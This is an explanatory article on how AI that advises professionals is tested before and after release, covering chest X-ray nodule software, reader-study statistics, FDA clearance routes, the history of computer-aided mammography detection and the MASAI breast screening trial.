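# Testing AI that advises professionals: reader studies, prospective trials and monitoring after release

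## How an AI adviser is tested before and after release

Advisory AI is software whose output goes to a professional who makes the final decision. Examples include a program that marks suspicious spots on chest X-rays and one that finds case law for lawyers. The professional stays responsible, but wrong advice can still do damage if people act on it, so makers, hospitals and regulators test the software in stages. A product can pass some stages only if someone has produced specified evidence.

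Medicine has the longest experience with these stages of testing. The usual sequence is a test of accuracy on stored cases, a reader study, a silent deployment, a prospective trial, authorisation by a regulator and monitoring after release. No rule fixes this list. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes three stages up to clinical evaluation, while *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* sets out six. Many products skip some stages, usually the expensive ones.

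qXR-LN, from Qure.ai in Mumbai, is a typical product. It marks suspected lung nodules, small spots that may be early cancers, on chest X-rays. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, cleared it for sale in December 2023. The public clearance file, FDA (2023), shows what evidence the company supplied.

### Accuracy on stored cases

Testing begins with old X-rays for which experts have determined the right answer. To test qXR-LN, its software for marking nodules on X-rays, Qure.ai used images from 40 sites in eight US states. Five readers certified by the American Board of Radiology studied the X-rays alongside the patients' CT scans, which show far more detail, and recorded the nodules visible on the X-rays. Qure.ai then compared the software's marks with theirs.

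Some invented counts show how to express the result. Suppose that a program reads 10,000 X-rays, of which 100 show a nodule.

| | Nodule | No nodule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the program flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it leaves unflagged, here 8,910 of 9,900, also 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are right, here 90 of 1,080, or about 8%. It is low because only 100 of the 10,000 X-rays show a nodule. If half of them did, the same program would have a positive predictive value of 90%. Test sets often contain a much higher share of disease than a clinic sees day to day, so a hospital that relies on the test set alone will expect too few false alarms.

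The program gives each X-ray a score and shows a mark if the score is above a threshold, which the developer chooses. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. AUC, short for "area under the curve", summarises performance across all thresholds. If every X-ray with a nodule is paired with every X-ray without one, which makes 990,000 pairs in the example, AUC is the share of pairs in which the X-ray with the nodule has the higher score, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A hospital cannot predict how many false alarms to expect from a high AUC alone, because that depends on the threshold and on how common the disease is.

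qXR-LN had an AUC of about 0.95 for whole X-rays, with a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 81%. For individual nodules, its sensitivity was 84%, with roughly one false mark for every five or six images.

Such figures mean little if the developers have tuned the software to the test images. FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends that test data come from clinical sites that supplied no development data, and that makers keep the test data away from the developers. It suggests using at least three US sites in different regions. It also recommends reporting results for subgroups of patients, because a good average can hide a poor result in one of them. Even a test that follows this advice measures only the software and cannot show what a doctor will do with the marks.

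### Reader studies, and why advice needs its own tests

The result of advice depends on both the human and the machine, and the invented counts show how much. Suppose a doctor working alone finds 80 of the 100 nodules, and the program flags 15 of the 20 she misses. If she keeps all her own findings and accepts every correct flag, she finds 95. But eleven of every twelve flags are false alarms, and a doctor who has learnt to distrust them may dismiss ten of the fifteen correct ones, which reduces the total to 85. If she also starts to treat an unmarked image as clear, she may miss the five nodules that she would have found alone but the program did not flag. The total is then 80, the same as without the program, even though the program's sensitivity was 90% throughout. Researchers call the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong automation bias.

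A reader study measures how well professionals and the software perform together. Professionals judge the same past cases with and without the software, and researchers compare the two sets of judgements using statistics that allow for differences among both readers and cases. For software that helps doctors interpret medical images, the FDA draft describes reader studies as typically the main test of performance.

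In Qure.ai's study, radiologists, lung specialists and emergency doctors read X-rays first without qXR-LN's marks and then with them. Their score rose from 0.73 to 0.81 on a measure related to AUC that gives credit only for marking the right place, and the share of nodules they found rose by about 12 percentage points. The public summary in the FDA file omits the number of doctors and X-rays, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how well the result would hold for other doctors.

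How much a program helps depends a good deal on who reads the X-rays. *Artificial intelligence-supported lung cancer detection by multi-institutional readers with multi-vendor chest radiographs*, a 2021 study of a different program, had nine general physicians and nine radiologists read 312 X-rays. The general physicians' sensitivity rose from 0.47 to 0.60 with the program's help, and they gained more than the radiologists did. Measuring the software's accuracy alone would not have shown that difference.

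In the same study, cancer was present in 59 of the 312 images, or 19%. Among the chest X-rays that British general practitioners request, the share is about 1.4%, according to Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*. Readers in an experiment see disease far more often than they do at work, and they know that no patient is waiting for their answer. A reader study can therefore show that the marks help under those conditions, but not whether they help in a busy department.

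### Silent deployment

A hospital can run the software on live cases before anyone acts on its output, hiding the results from the staff who make the decisions. This is called silent or shadow deployment, and it catches faults that testing on stored data cannot reveal.

Kwong and colleagues found such a fault at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. Their model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on stored images, but on 523 kidneys from new patients in late 2020 it was 0.50, the same as guessing, and at the chosen threshold the model flagged every kidney. The new patients were younger, but correcting for age barely helped. The main problem was the file format, because the training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUC to about 0.85. After retraining, the AUC was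 above 0.9 on a second set of live cases. No child's care had depended on the faulty version.

Bramley and colleagues instead used the method to choose settings. In seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester, they ran a program from Annalise.ai on 13,802 X-rays from general practice. The program can report 124 kinds of finding, and the team had to decide which should move an X-ray to the front of the reporting queue. Their preferred list gave a sensitivity of 96% and specificity of 79%. The positive predictive value was 4.4%, so about one flagged X-ray in 23 would show a cancer.

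Those numbers rest on assumptions that are hard to avoid in a silent deployment. The observation period was too short to learn which patients had cancer, so the team assumed that 1% did. They took the 96% sensitivity from 1,282 older X-rays of confirmed cancer patients, and only from those in which the original report had already noted something that needed follow-up. That may be the right group for sorting a queue, as the team argues, but the figure doesn't measure whether the program finds cancers that human readers miss. At least one author is affiliated with the program's maker.

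Silent deployment doesn't show how professionals and the AI perform together, because the professionals don't see its output. Practice also varies widely, and the 2026 review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found that the stage is not yet standardised. Researchers in Project CANAIRI, which is writing guidance for silent deployment, would like it to be mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

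### Prospective trials

In a prospective trial, researchers choose the design and outcomes before following new cases. In a randomised trial, they randomly assign patients to the new method or a comparison group, so a difference between the groups is probably due to the method. They judge the method by the primary outcome, which they name in advance.

*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports the LungIMPACT trial, which covered 93,326 chest X-rays at five English hospital trusts. The trial used version 4.0 of qXR, from the maker of qXR-LN (AuntMinnie, *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis*). On randomly chosen days, the software moved suspicious X-rays up the reporting queue, and on other days the queue kept its usual order. The primary outcomes were the time to a CT scan and the time to a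 lung cancer diagnosis.

Prioritisation cut the median time to a report from 47 hours to 34, as its designers intended. But the median wait for a CT scan was 53 days in both groups, and the median time to diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Woznitza and colleagues suggest that the hospitals lacked the capacity to report X-rays immediately and bring later appointments forward. In an earlier, smaller study by members of the team, radiographers read X-rays immediately and sent suspicious cases straight to a same-day scan, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. No test on stored X-rays could have predicted that faster reporting would fail to bring scans or diagnoses forward in the later trial.

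Trials also have limits. The software's findings were available in both arms of LungIMPACT, so comparing them cannot show whether the findings made the reports more accurate. The result also may not apply to a hospital with spare scanner capacity. Even a large trial can miss a harm that affects one patient in 100,000.

### Intended use and the three US routes

Regulators judge evidence against a product's intended use, which is the maker's statement of what it does, for whom and in which setting. The statement for qXR-LN covers only nodules 6 to 30 mm across, on frontal X-rays of adults, with the software as a second reader that supports the physician. Qure.ai does not offer the software's marks as a basis for ruling out disease. LungIMPACT tested reordering a queue, which is a different intended use, so it neither confirms nor refutes the claim that the FDA cleared. The same code can have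 two intended uses, and each needs its own evidence. Annalise.ai's program, for example, has one for marking images and another for triage.

In the United States, software that meets the legal definition of a medical device (Congress has exempted some decision support) falls into Class I, II or III, from low risk to high. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes three main routes to market:

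- The 510(k) route, named after a section of the law, serves mostly moderate-risk devices. The maker must show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, the predicate, in intended use, technology and performance. The route does not demand a prospective study in patients.
- De Novo classification is for a new kind of device of low or moderate risk. With no predicate to lean on, the maker has to show that the benefits outweigh the risks, often with clinical data, and the product can then serve as a predicate for others.
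- Premarket approval applies to Class III. It demands clinical evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

qXR-LN took the 510(k) route, with a Samsung nodule detector as its predicate. The Samsung product covers nodules from 10 mm, qXR-LN from 6 mm. Their sensitivities were 81% and 84%, but the summary reports no test of both programs on the same X-rays. The clinical evidence consisted of the stored-case test and the reader study, both on past images.

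Of 903 AI devices on the FDA's list up to August 2024, 877 had 510(k) clearance and 22 had come through De Novo, according to RAPS (2025), a society of regulatory professionals. The list had grown to 1,614 entries by its update of 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The FDA does not consider the list exhaustive.

Regulators often authorise AI devices before any prospective trial, and most products never have one. Rawan Abulibdeh of the University of Toronto and colleagues searched registries and journals for trials of 1,357 authorised AI devices. They could link only 2.5% of the devices to registered prospective trials and found three that anyone had evaluated for clinical effectiveness, as HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reported. Such a search will miss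 unpublished work, but it would have to miss a great deal for most devices to have had a prospective trial.

### Surveillance after release

Post-market surveillance means collecting evidence on a product once it is in use. It can detect harms too rare to show up in a trial. It can also detect drift, which is a change in performance caused by changes in patients, equipment, medical practice or the software. US law requires device makers to report adverse events, and a maker or the FDA can start a recall.

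Recalls suggest that some faults surface early. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports a study of 950 AI devices that found 182 recall events involving 60 of the devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause.

Reports and recalls depend on somebody noticing a fault and tracing it to the software. A frozen screen is easy to notice, but a nodule that both the doctor and the program missed may only be discovered a year later, as a cancer that nobody connects with the old X-ray. Reports also rarely include the total number of cases the software handled, so nobody can calculate a rate of harm from them. Hospitals could make up for this by checking the software's performance themselves, but *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little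 direct evidence of how organisations monitor or retire their models. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has asked the FDA to report whether it needs new powers to oversee AI devices in use.

### How far the comparison with drug trials goes

The stages of testing an AI adviser roughly match those for a new drug. Tests on stored cases resemble the laboratory and animal work done before a drug is given to people. Reader studies and silent deployment roughly correspond to phases 1 and 2. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people to look for toxic effects and find a dose, and in phase 2 they look for signs of benefit in a larger group, often a few hundred patients. A prospective trial corresponds to phase 3, when researchers compare the drug with a placebo or the standard treatment, usually in a randomised trial. Surveillance corresponds to phase 4, when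 they follow the drug after approval.

Abulibdeh and colleagues want the FDA to move towards this model. As epocrates reported, they propose validating AI tools on representative past cases before clearance, studying them prospectively in real workflows around the time of clearance, and running trials of patient outcomes at several centres afterwards. Even this plan puts the outcome trials after release, whereas drug regulators usually want them before.

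Software is easier to test than a drug in some ways. A hospital can run a program for months without affecting anyone's care, whereas testing a drug on patients exposes them to its effects. A doctor can also read the same X-ray twice, with and without the program's marks.

The comparison breaks down over what happens on release. A drug spreads at the pace of factories and prescriptions, and early patients may reveal a problem while the numbers are still small. A vendor can copy a program to hundreds of hospitals in a day, and any fault goes with it. (So, to be fair, does the repair.)

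Software also changes, so the version in use may not be the one its makers tested, whereas a tablet on sale has the same active ingredient as the tablet in phase 3. In its draft, the FDA therefore asks makers to disclose and assess any differences. The first X-ray in the LungIMPACT trial was taken in July 2023, and the results were published in March 2026. A model updated weekly would have had more than a hundred versions in that time. US law normally requires a new submission for significant changes to a device, though the FDA can now authorise a list of planned changes in advance.

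The biggest gap concerns tasks that nobody tested. Drugs have this gap too, because doctors sometimes prescribe them for unapproved purposes. qXR-LN can only mark spots on chest X-rays, so its makers could test that task directly. But a large language model produces text in reply to almost any request, and may get questions about a drug dose, a rash and a consent form on the same day. A reader study on one of these tasks is weak evidence about the others. As of September 2026, the FDA had authorised no device that uses a large language model or other generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*.

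## Computer-aided detection in mammography: approved on small studies, little benefit in practice

The first AI adviser that doctors used on a large scale marked suspicious spots on mammograms, the X-rays used to screen women for breast cancer. Radiologists call such software computer-aided detection, or CAD. According to *M1000 IMAGECHECKER (P970058)*, a page from the medical software consultancy Innolitics, the FDA defines CAD as software that directs clinicians' attention to parts of an image that may show something abnormal. It does not replace the radiologist's review or recommend a diagnosis.

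The FDA approved the first computer-aided detection (CAD) product for mammography, R2 Technology's ImageChecker M1000, in June 1998. Ten years later, radiologists were using CAD on most American screening mammograms. Researchers who checked the results of routine screening found little or no benefit.

### What the 1998 approval rested on

The ImageChecker scanned each film mammogram with a laser and ran two algorithms on the digital copy, according to *Expanding Horizons*, a review of AI in breast imaging. One searched for calcifications, defined as at least three bright spots above a set threshold. The other searched for masses, which are larger and have lines radiating from the centre. R2 trained the system on only a few hundred cases. The radiologist first read the films as usual, then switched on the marks and rechecked those places. FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record gives the purpose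 as minimising "observational oversights", meaning suspicious areas the radiologist could have seen but did not notice.

According to FDA (1998), radiologists found about 80 of every 100 cancers in screened women. Of the 20 they missed, about half had suspicious features that they overlooked, and the other half had such features but looked benign. The agency announced that the ImageChecker raised the detection rate from about 80 in 100 to almost 88. It based its approval on the manufacturer's studies, which covered more than 40,000 mammograms, and on the advice of its radiology panel. The panel endorsed the device unanimously, according to The Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel*.

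"Almost 88" was probably a projection, not a count of cancers that radiologists found with the software's help. The total comes to 87.5 if the software marks three-quarters of the ten overlooked cancers and the radiologist acts on every mark. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) describes the early supporting studies as laboratory work that measured whether CAD could mark cancers on selected mammograms. One of the studies usually credited with the approval covered 115 missed cancers, so the claim about sensitivity rested on far fewer cases than the figure of 40,000 suggests.

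A later study, *Improvement in sensitivity of screening mammography with computer-aided detection* (2003), shows how researchers find missed cancers for this purpose. Three radiologists reviewed 377 mammograms that other doctors had read as normal or benign 9 to 24 months before the woman's cancer diagnosis. In 177 cases they recommended further tests at the exact spot where the cancer later appeared, and the team counted these as missed cancers. Running software on such images shows how many of the cancers it marks, but not how many of those marks a radiologist would have accepted. In one early study, radiologists rejected 97.4% of all CAD marks, according to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a review of the technology.

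The evidence for a rival product, which the FDA approved in 2002, had the same weakness. According to Innolitics, the software found lesions worth investigating in 23% of earlier mammograms that doctors had read as negative. The sensitivity figure came from testing the software alone. Ten radiologists also read screening mammograms with and without it, but that test measured false alarms.

R2 kept changing its product. Within seven months of the 1998 approval, the FDA accepted a version with far fewer stray marks, according to *P970058 S002*, an entry in the medical device database beudamed. In February 1999 the FDA also approved R2's plan for a study after release, according to beudamed's *P970058 S003*. R2 tested a later version on data from the trials behind the 1998 approval, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *New version R2 Technology's CAD system clears FDA*. Reusing old test data makes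 it easy to compare versions, but each reuse gives developers another chance to fit the software to those images.

### Payment and spread

In 2001, radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms, according to Lehman and colleagues. Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used CAD for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* also attributes CAD's spread to this payment.

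By 2015 Medicare was paying about $7 per examination for computer-aided detection, and many private insurers were paying more than $20. Lehman and colleagues estimated the national total at over $400 million a year. Clinics received the fee whether or not the software's marks changed anything.

### Two large studies of routine use

Joshua Fenton and colleagues published the first large study in 2007. They collected 429,345 mammograms of 222,135 women, taken at 43 centres in Washington state, New Hampshire and Colorado between 1998 and 2002, and used cancer registries to find out who was diagnosed with cancer within a year. Seven of the centres started using the ImageChecker during that time, so the team could compare those seven before and after the change, and with the 36 centres that never adopted it.

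At the seven centres, radiologists recalled more healthy women for further tests once they had CAD, and the biopsy rate rose by about 20%, but the number of cancers they found barely changed. Across all 43 centres, after adjusting for differences among patients and radiologists, the AUC was lower with CAD (0.871) than without it (0.919). MDedge's *Computer-Aided Detection Cut Mammogram Accuracy* reported that Ferris Hall, in an accompanying editorial, described the results as surprising and disappointing.

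The study's one serious weakness, which the researchers acknowledged, was that only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer. The observed rise in sensitivity from 80% to 84% could therefore have been a real gain or chance. The researchers estimated that a study would need around 750,000 mammograms to settle the question.

Lehman and colleagues came close to that number. They analysed 625,625 digital mammograms of 323,973 women, which 271 radiologists at 66 centres had read between 2003 and 2009. By then digital mammography was replacing film, and many radiologists had used CAD for years. Excluding each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the results.

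| | Fenton, before CAD | Fenton, with CAD | Lehman, without CAD | Lehman, with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 84,900 | 31,186 | 129,807 | 495,818 |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Of these, ductal carcinoma in situ | 1.17 | 1.57 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The Fenton columns cover only the seven centres that adopted CAD. Ductal carcinoma in situ, in the last row, means abnormal cells still confined to a milk duct, which may never spread. Radiologists found more of it with CAD in both studies, though the increase in the rate in Fenton's study could be due to chance. In that study they also found slightly fewer invasive cancers with CAD, which could be due to chance too. Finding more early disease may help some women, but it also means treating others for disease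 that would never have harmed them.

Lehman and colleagues also looked at 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD. This comparison removes differences between radiologists. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without. The team advises caution because this was a subgroup analysis. These radiologists also used CAD for most of their work and may have turned to it for harder cases.

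Other studies favoured CAD. *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer* presents a 2008 study by Mathew Gromet as a strong rebuttal to Fenton. Gromet compared 118,808 mammograms, each read by one radiologist using CAD, with 112,413 each read by two radiologists. He found that CAD raised a single reader's sensitivity with only a small increase in recalls. Lehman and colleagues classify his study as one that used historical controls, so other changes between 2001 and 2005 may account for part of the gain.

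In an earlier study by Freer and Ulissey, radiologists recorded an assessment before seeing the software's marks and another immediately afterwards. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* reports that they found 19.5% more cancers after seeing the marks, but this was 8 cancers on top of 41. Radiologists may also read a mammogram less carefully the first time if they know they will look at it again.

Sensitivity can understate the benefit of finding cancers early, because those cancers add to the total as well as to the number found. Suppose that 100 cancers come to light within a year of screening, and the radiologist has found 80 of them. CAD then helps her find five more, which would otherwise have stayed hidden for another two years. Her sensitivity rises only from 80% to 81% (85 out of 105). The number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms does not have this problem, and it was flat in both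 large studies.

A 2011 study also found lower specificity with CAD and no gain in sensitivity, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), a randomised trial of 31,057 women, tested whether one reader with CAD could match two readers without it. This comparison matters in countries where two people read every mammogram, but it doesn't show what CAD adds for a radiologist working alone.

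### How a multi-reader multi-case study works

Counting the software's marks on missed cancers leaves out the radiologist's decision. Researchers usually include that decision by running a five-step reader study with several doctors, known as a multi-reader multi-case study.

1. The researchers choose the cases, following rules that they set in advance. They need confirmed cancers, healthy breasts and harmless lesions that resemble cancer. If every cancer is obvious, the doctors will find them all unaided and the software can add nothing. If the researchers pick cancers that the software handles well, it will look better than it is.
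2. They fix the true answer for each case. A biopsy can confirm a cancer, and a clear mammogram a year or more later is good evidence that a woman was healthy. The software's output must play no part in this.
3. Each doctor reads each case with the software and without it, and scores how suspicious it looks. Half of the doctors usually start with the software and half without, so that practice favours neither condition.
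4. Between the two readings the researchers leave a washout period, often of four weeks or more, so that the doctors forget the images. Some studies skip this and show the marks straight after the unaided reading, as Qure.ai did with qXR-LN. That order matches the way a second reader works, but it has the same weakness as Freer and Ulissey's study.
5. The researchers calculate an AUC for each doctor in each condition, take the difference, and average it over the doctors.

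The average difference is uncertain for two reasons. Other cases might have given another result, and so might other doctors. The statisticians Nancy Obuchowski and Howard Rockette devised a model that accounts for both. With J readers, the variance of the average difference in AUC is:

Var(difference) = (2/J) × [T + E − C1 + (J − 1) × (C2 − C3)]

- T measures how much the effect of the software varies from one reader to another.
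- E is the error in a single reader's AUC, which arises because the study has only a limited number of cases.
- C1 is the covariance between the errors of the same reader in the two conditions. A set of unusually hard cases lowers both of her scores, so part of the error cancels out when the researchers subtract one from the other.
- C2 is the covariance between the errors of two different readers in the same condition.
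- C3 is the covariance between the errors of two different readers in different conditions.

Adding cases shrinks E and the three covariances towards zero, but T stays the same, so the variance cannot fall below 2T/J however many mammograms the study includes. More cases give a more exact measurement of these particular doctors, but only more readers can show how much the software would help other doctors. Similarly, an unlimited number of readers would still leave a variance of 2 × (C2 − C3) from the choice of cases.

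In a reader study of one newer mammography program, summarised by Innolitics, the AUC rose from 0.769 to 0.798, a gain of 0.029. Suppose the gain varies among doctors with a standard deviation of 0.03. With unlimited cases, the standard error of the average gain would be about 0.013 for five readers and 0.007 for twenty. A gain of 0.029 would be about two standard errors with five readers, which is weak evidence, and more than four with twenty.

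### Enriched case sets

Cancer is too rare in screening for researchers to use an unselected set of mammograms. If 0.6% of women have cancer, a study needs about 33,000 mammograms to include 200 cancers, and ten doctors reading each one twice would make more than 660,000 readings. With 200 cancers and 200 healthy cases, they make 8,000. Researchers call such a set enriched because its share of cancers is much higher than in screening.

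Enrichment also inflates the positive predictive value, here for 10,000 mammograms read with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%.

| | Half are cancers | 0.6% are cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers | 5,000 | 60 |
| Cancers with a positive reading | 4,250 | 51 |
| Healthy women with a positive reading | 500 | 994 |
| Positive predictive value | 89% | 5% |

Sensitivity, specificity and AUC do not mathematically depend on the share of cases that are cancers, which is the usual justification for testing on sets enriched with cancers. This assumes that doctors read the same way whatever the share, and there is good reason to doubt that with CAD. Suppose the software makes two false marks on each mammogram and correctly marks 85% of cancers. If half the cases are cancers, about one mark in six is right, and a doctor soon learns to take the marks seriously. In screening, only about one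 mark in 400 is right, so a doctor has much less reason to do so.

Most of those correct marks will be on cancers the radiologist has already seen. On the most optimistic estimate Lehman and colleagues consider, CAD reveals one otherwise missed cancer in every 1,000 women. To catch that cancer, the radiologist must pick out the one mark on it and dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false ones.

### Reading in the laboratory and in the clinic

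David Gur and colleagues' *The "laboratory" effect* (2008) tested whether radiologists read mammograms differently in an experiment than in the clinic. Nine experienced radiologists each reread mammograms they had read in the clinic, mixed with a second set that all nine read. Both sets were enriched. The researchers compared each radiologist's laboratory and clinical readings of the same images.

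On average, the radiologists performed better in the clinic than in the laboratory and differed less from one another. Gur and colleagues concluded that laboratory experiments may be a poor guide to both how well radiologists perform in practice and how much they vary.

The study did not involve CAD, so it is only indirect evidence about the ImageChecker. But if radiologists miss more cancers in an experiment than in a clinic, the software has more to catch, and its benefit will look larger than it would in practice. The study also had only nine radiologists, a small number given the formula above.

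### Why the benefit did not appear in practice

The laboratory setting only partly explains why the early studies were misleading, because a good reader study can also give a discouraging result. Lehman and colleagues cite one, using digital mammograms from a large screening trial, in which CAD neither improved nor worsened the radiologists' interpretations. If the FDA had seen a study like that before 1998, it might have doubted that CAD helped. The larger fault in the early studies was that they counted a cancer radiologists had missed as found if CAD marked it.

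Weak algorithms explain much of the software's poor performance in practice. They produced so many false marks that a radiologist who followed them all would recall nearly everyone, while ignoring them all would remove any benefit. The software was also better at finding calcifications than masses, which fits the extra ductal carcinoma in situ, as this often appears as calcifications. Newer programs are trained on far more images, and one did better in the randomised MASAI trial, which the next section covers.

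CAD may also have changed how radiologists read. In a reader study by Taplin and colleagues, described by Lehman and colleagues, radiologists were less likely to call a visible, noncalcified lesion abnormal if the software had not marked it. This form of automation bias could explain why the 107 radiologists did worse with CAD. Radiologists were supposed to complete their own reading before looking at the software's marks, but neither large study recorded whether they did. The evidence for this explanation is suggestive, but weaker than the evidence about false marks.

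Payment for CAD explains how a product with unproven benefit reached most American women within a few years and why clinics had little reason to drop it after 2007, but not why CAD failed to find more cancers. Payment also made a proper trial less urgent for the makers, who were already selling the software.

### The case for reader studies, and what the FDA asks of them

Reader studies still have strong advantages. A team can finish one in months, while Lehman and colleagues needed seven years of mammograms and a year of follow-up for each woman. A reader study also costs far less than a trial with tens of thousands of patients. For a rare disease it may be the only practical test, because even a large hospital may see just a few cases a year. Each doctor reads cases with and without the software, which removes much of the variation that affected the studies of routine use. When a maker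 changes its software, it can repeat the study before releasing the new version.

The FDA relies on reader studies more openly than it did in 1998. In February 2020 it moved CAD for mammograms from Class III to Class II, which opened the cheaper 510(k) route to new products. In exchange, makers must meet special conditions, which also apply to software that marks lung nodules on X-rays. According to the text that Innolitics reproduces, the maker must specify its test methods and data in advance and show that the device "improves reader performance in the intended use population". It can show this with a reader study or, where appropriate, with tests of the software alone or side-by-side comparisons.

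The test set must include enough cases from important groups of patients to give a usable estimate for each group. Makers must also describe how doctors should read with the software, what training they need, and when it may fail. Evidence that the software could have marked a cancer that doctors missed would not be enough without evidence that doctors read better with it.

These conditions do not include a study of routine screening. The clinical evidence for MammoScreen 4, a newer program, consisted of three multi-reader multi-case studies, one for each of three types or combinations of breast image, according to Innolitics. Radiologists had a higher AUC with the program than without it. Before selling the program, the maker did not have to show that radiologists also find more cancers with it in a busy clinic.

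## The MASAI trial: AI-supported breast screening tested on more than 100,000 women

Transpara, from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, is mammography software from the generation after CAD. Like CAD, it was first tested in a reader study on a small, enriched set of cases. Researchers in southern Sweden then ran a randomised trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), comparing it with ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, showed that screening with Transpara was not much worse than ordinary screening and may have been better, while radiologists did far less reading. This finding is narrower than the 12% fall in missed cancers that news reports emphasised.

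### From 240 cases to a screening programme

In Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues' 2019 reader study, radiologists judged 240 cases with and without Transpara. *Artificial intelligence in mammography*, a systematic review, reports that their AUC rose by 0.02 with the program's help. The gain was small, but if the program made no difference, a gain that large would turn up in only about two studies in 1,000.

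According to *AI-aided detection of malignant lesions in mammography screening*, cancers made up 25% to 42% of the cases in the early studies of Transpara, compared with an expected 0.5% to 0.8% in screening. Those studies therefore had the same weakness as all enriched sets.

*Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* also tested Transpara on old screening mammograms, from 461 Swedish women whose cancers were later diagnosed between screenings. Other studies of this kind, using the version later chosen for MASAI, found that Transpara gave its highest risk score in about 45% of such cases. But experience with CAD suggested that radiologists might not act on such findings in practice, so Transpara still needed to be tested in live screening.

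### What happened to each mammogram

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes the trial's design. Women came to four ordinary screening sites in and around Malmö, and only 127 of the first 80,160 opted out. After the radiographer took the images, the hospital's image archive randomly assigned the examination to one of two groups. Neither the woman nor the radiographer knew the group, but the radiologists did.

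In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI, as was normal in the region. In the other group, Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 to 10, they could also see marks on suspicious spots, after a first look without them. For the 1% of examinations with the highest risk, they were instructed to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. A radiologist always made the final decision.

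The team limited the marks to about 30% of examinations, which avoided much of the clutter that had made CAD easy to ignore. Unusually, they also hoped to exploit automation bias. A radiologist who knows an examination is low-risk should be less inclined to recall a healthy woman, and one who knows it is high-risk should look harder.

The scores separated the women well. This table covers roughly the first 40,000 women in the AI group, excluding 306 whose images the software failed to score.

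| Risk score | Radiologists | Examinations | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

The table can't show how many cancers the radiologists missed. If Transpara gave a cancer a low score and the single reader passed it as normal, the mistake would appear only later, when the woman became ill.

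### Why the trial counted interval cancers

MASAI's primary outcome was the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

Counting the cancers found at screening would have been quicker, but that count does not distinguish cancers that would have killed the woman from those that would never have troubled her. Interval cancers have already caused illness, and they generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. A method that finds many more cancers without reducing interval cancers may be finding mostly harmless ones. Lång and colleagues give the example of tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography that finds more cancers than ordinary mammography. Nobody has convincingly shown that it reduces interval cancers.

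Some interval cancers grow so fast that no reader could have seen them at the last screening. In past studies, only about 20% to 30% showed highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram. Software that helps radiologists read mammograms can therefore prevent only a minority of interval cancers, so a trial must enroll a very large number of women to detect the effect.

### An early safety check

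Most women in the AI group would have their mammograms read by only one radiologist, and it would take years to count the interval cancers that would show whether this was safe. The team therefore planned an earlier check, once 80,000 women had enrolled. They expected radiologists in the control group to find about 5 cancers per 1,000 women, and could stop the trial if the rate in the AI group was 3 or less. This check was crude, since a fall from 5 to 3.5 would not have met the threshold for stopping.

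In September 2022, the researchers found that radiologists had detected 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the control group, or 6.1 and 5.1 per 1,000 women screened. The difference was just short of statistical significance. The false positive rate was 1.5% in both groups, whereas CAD had increased false positives in Fenton's study.

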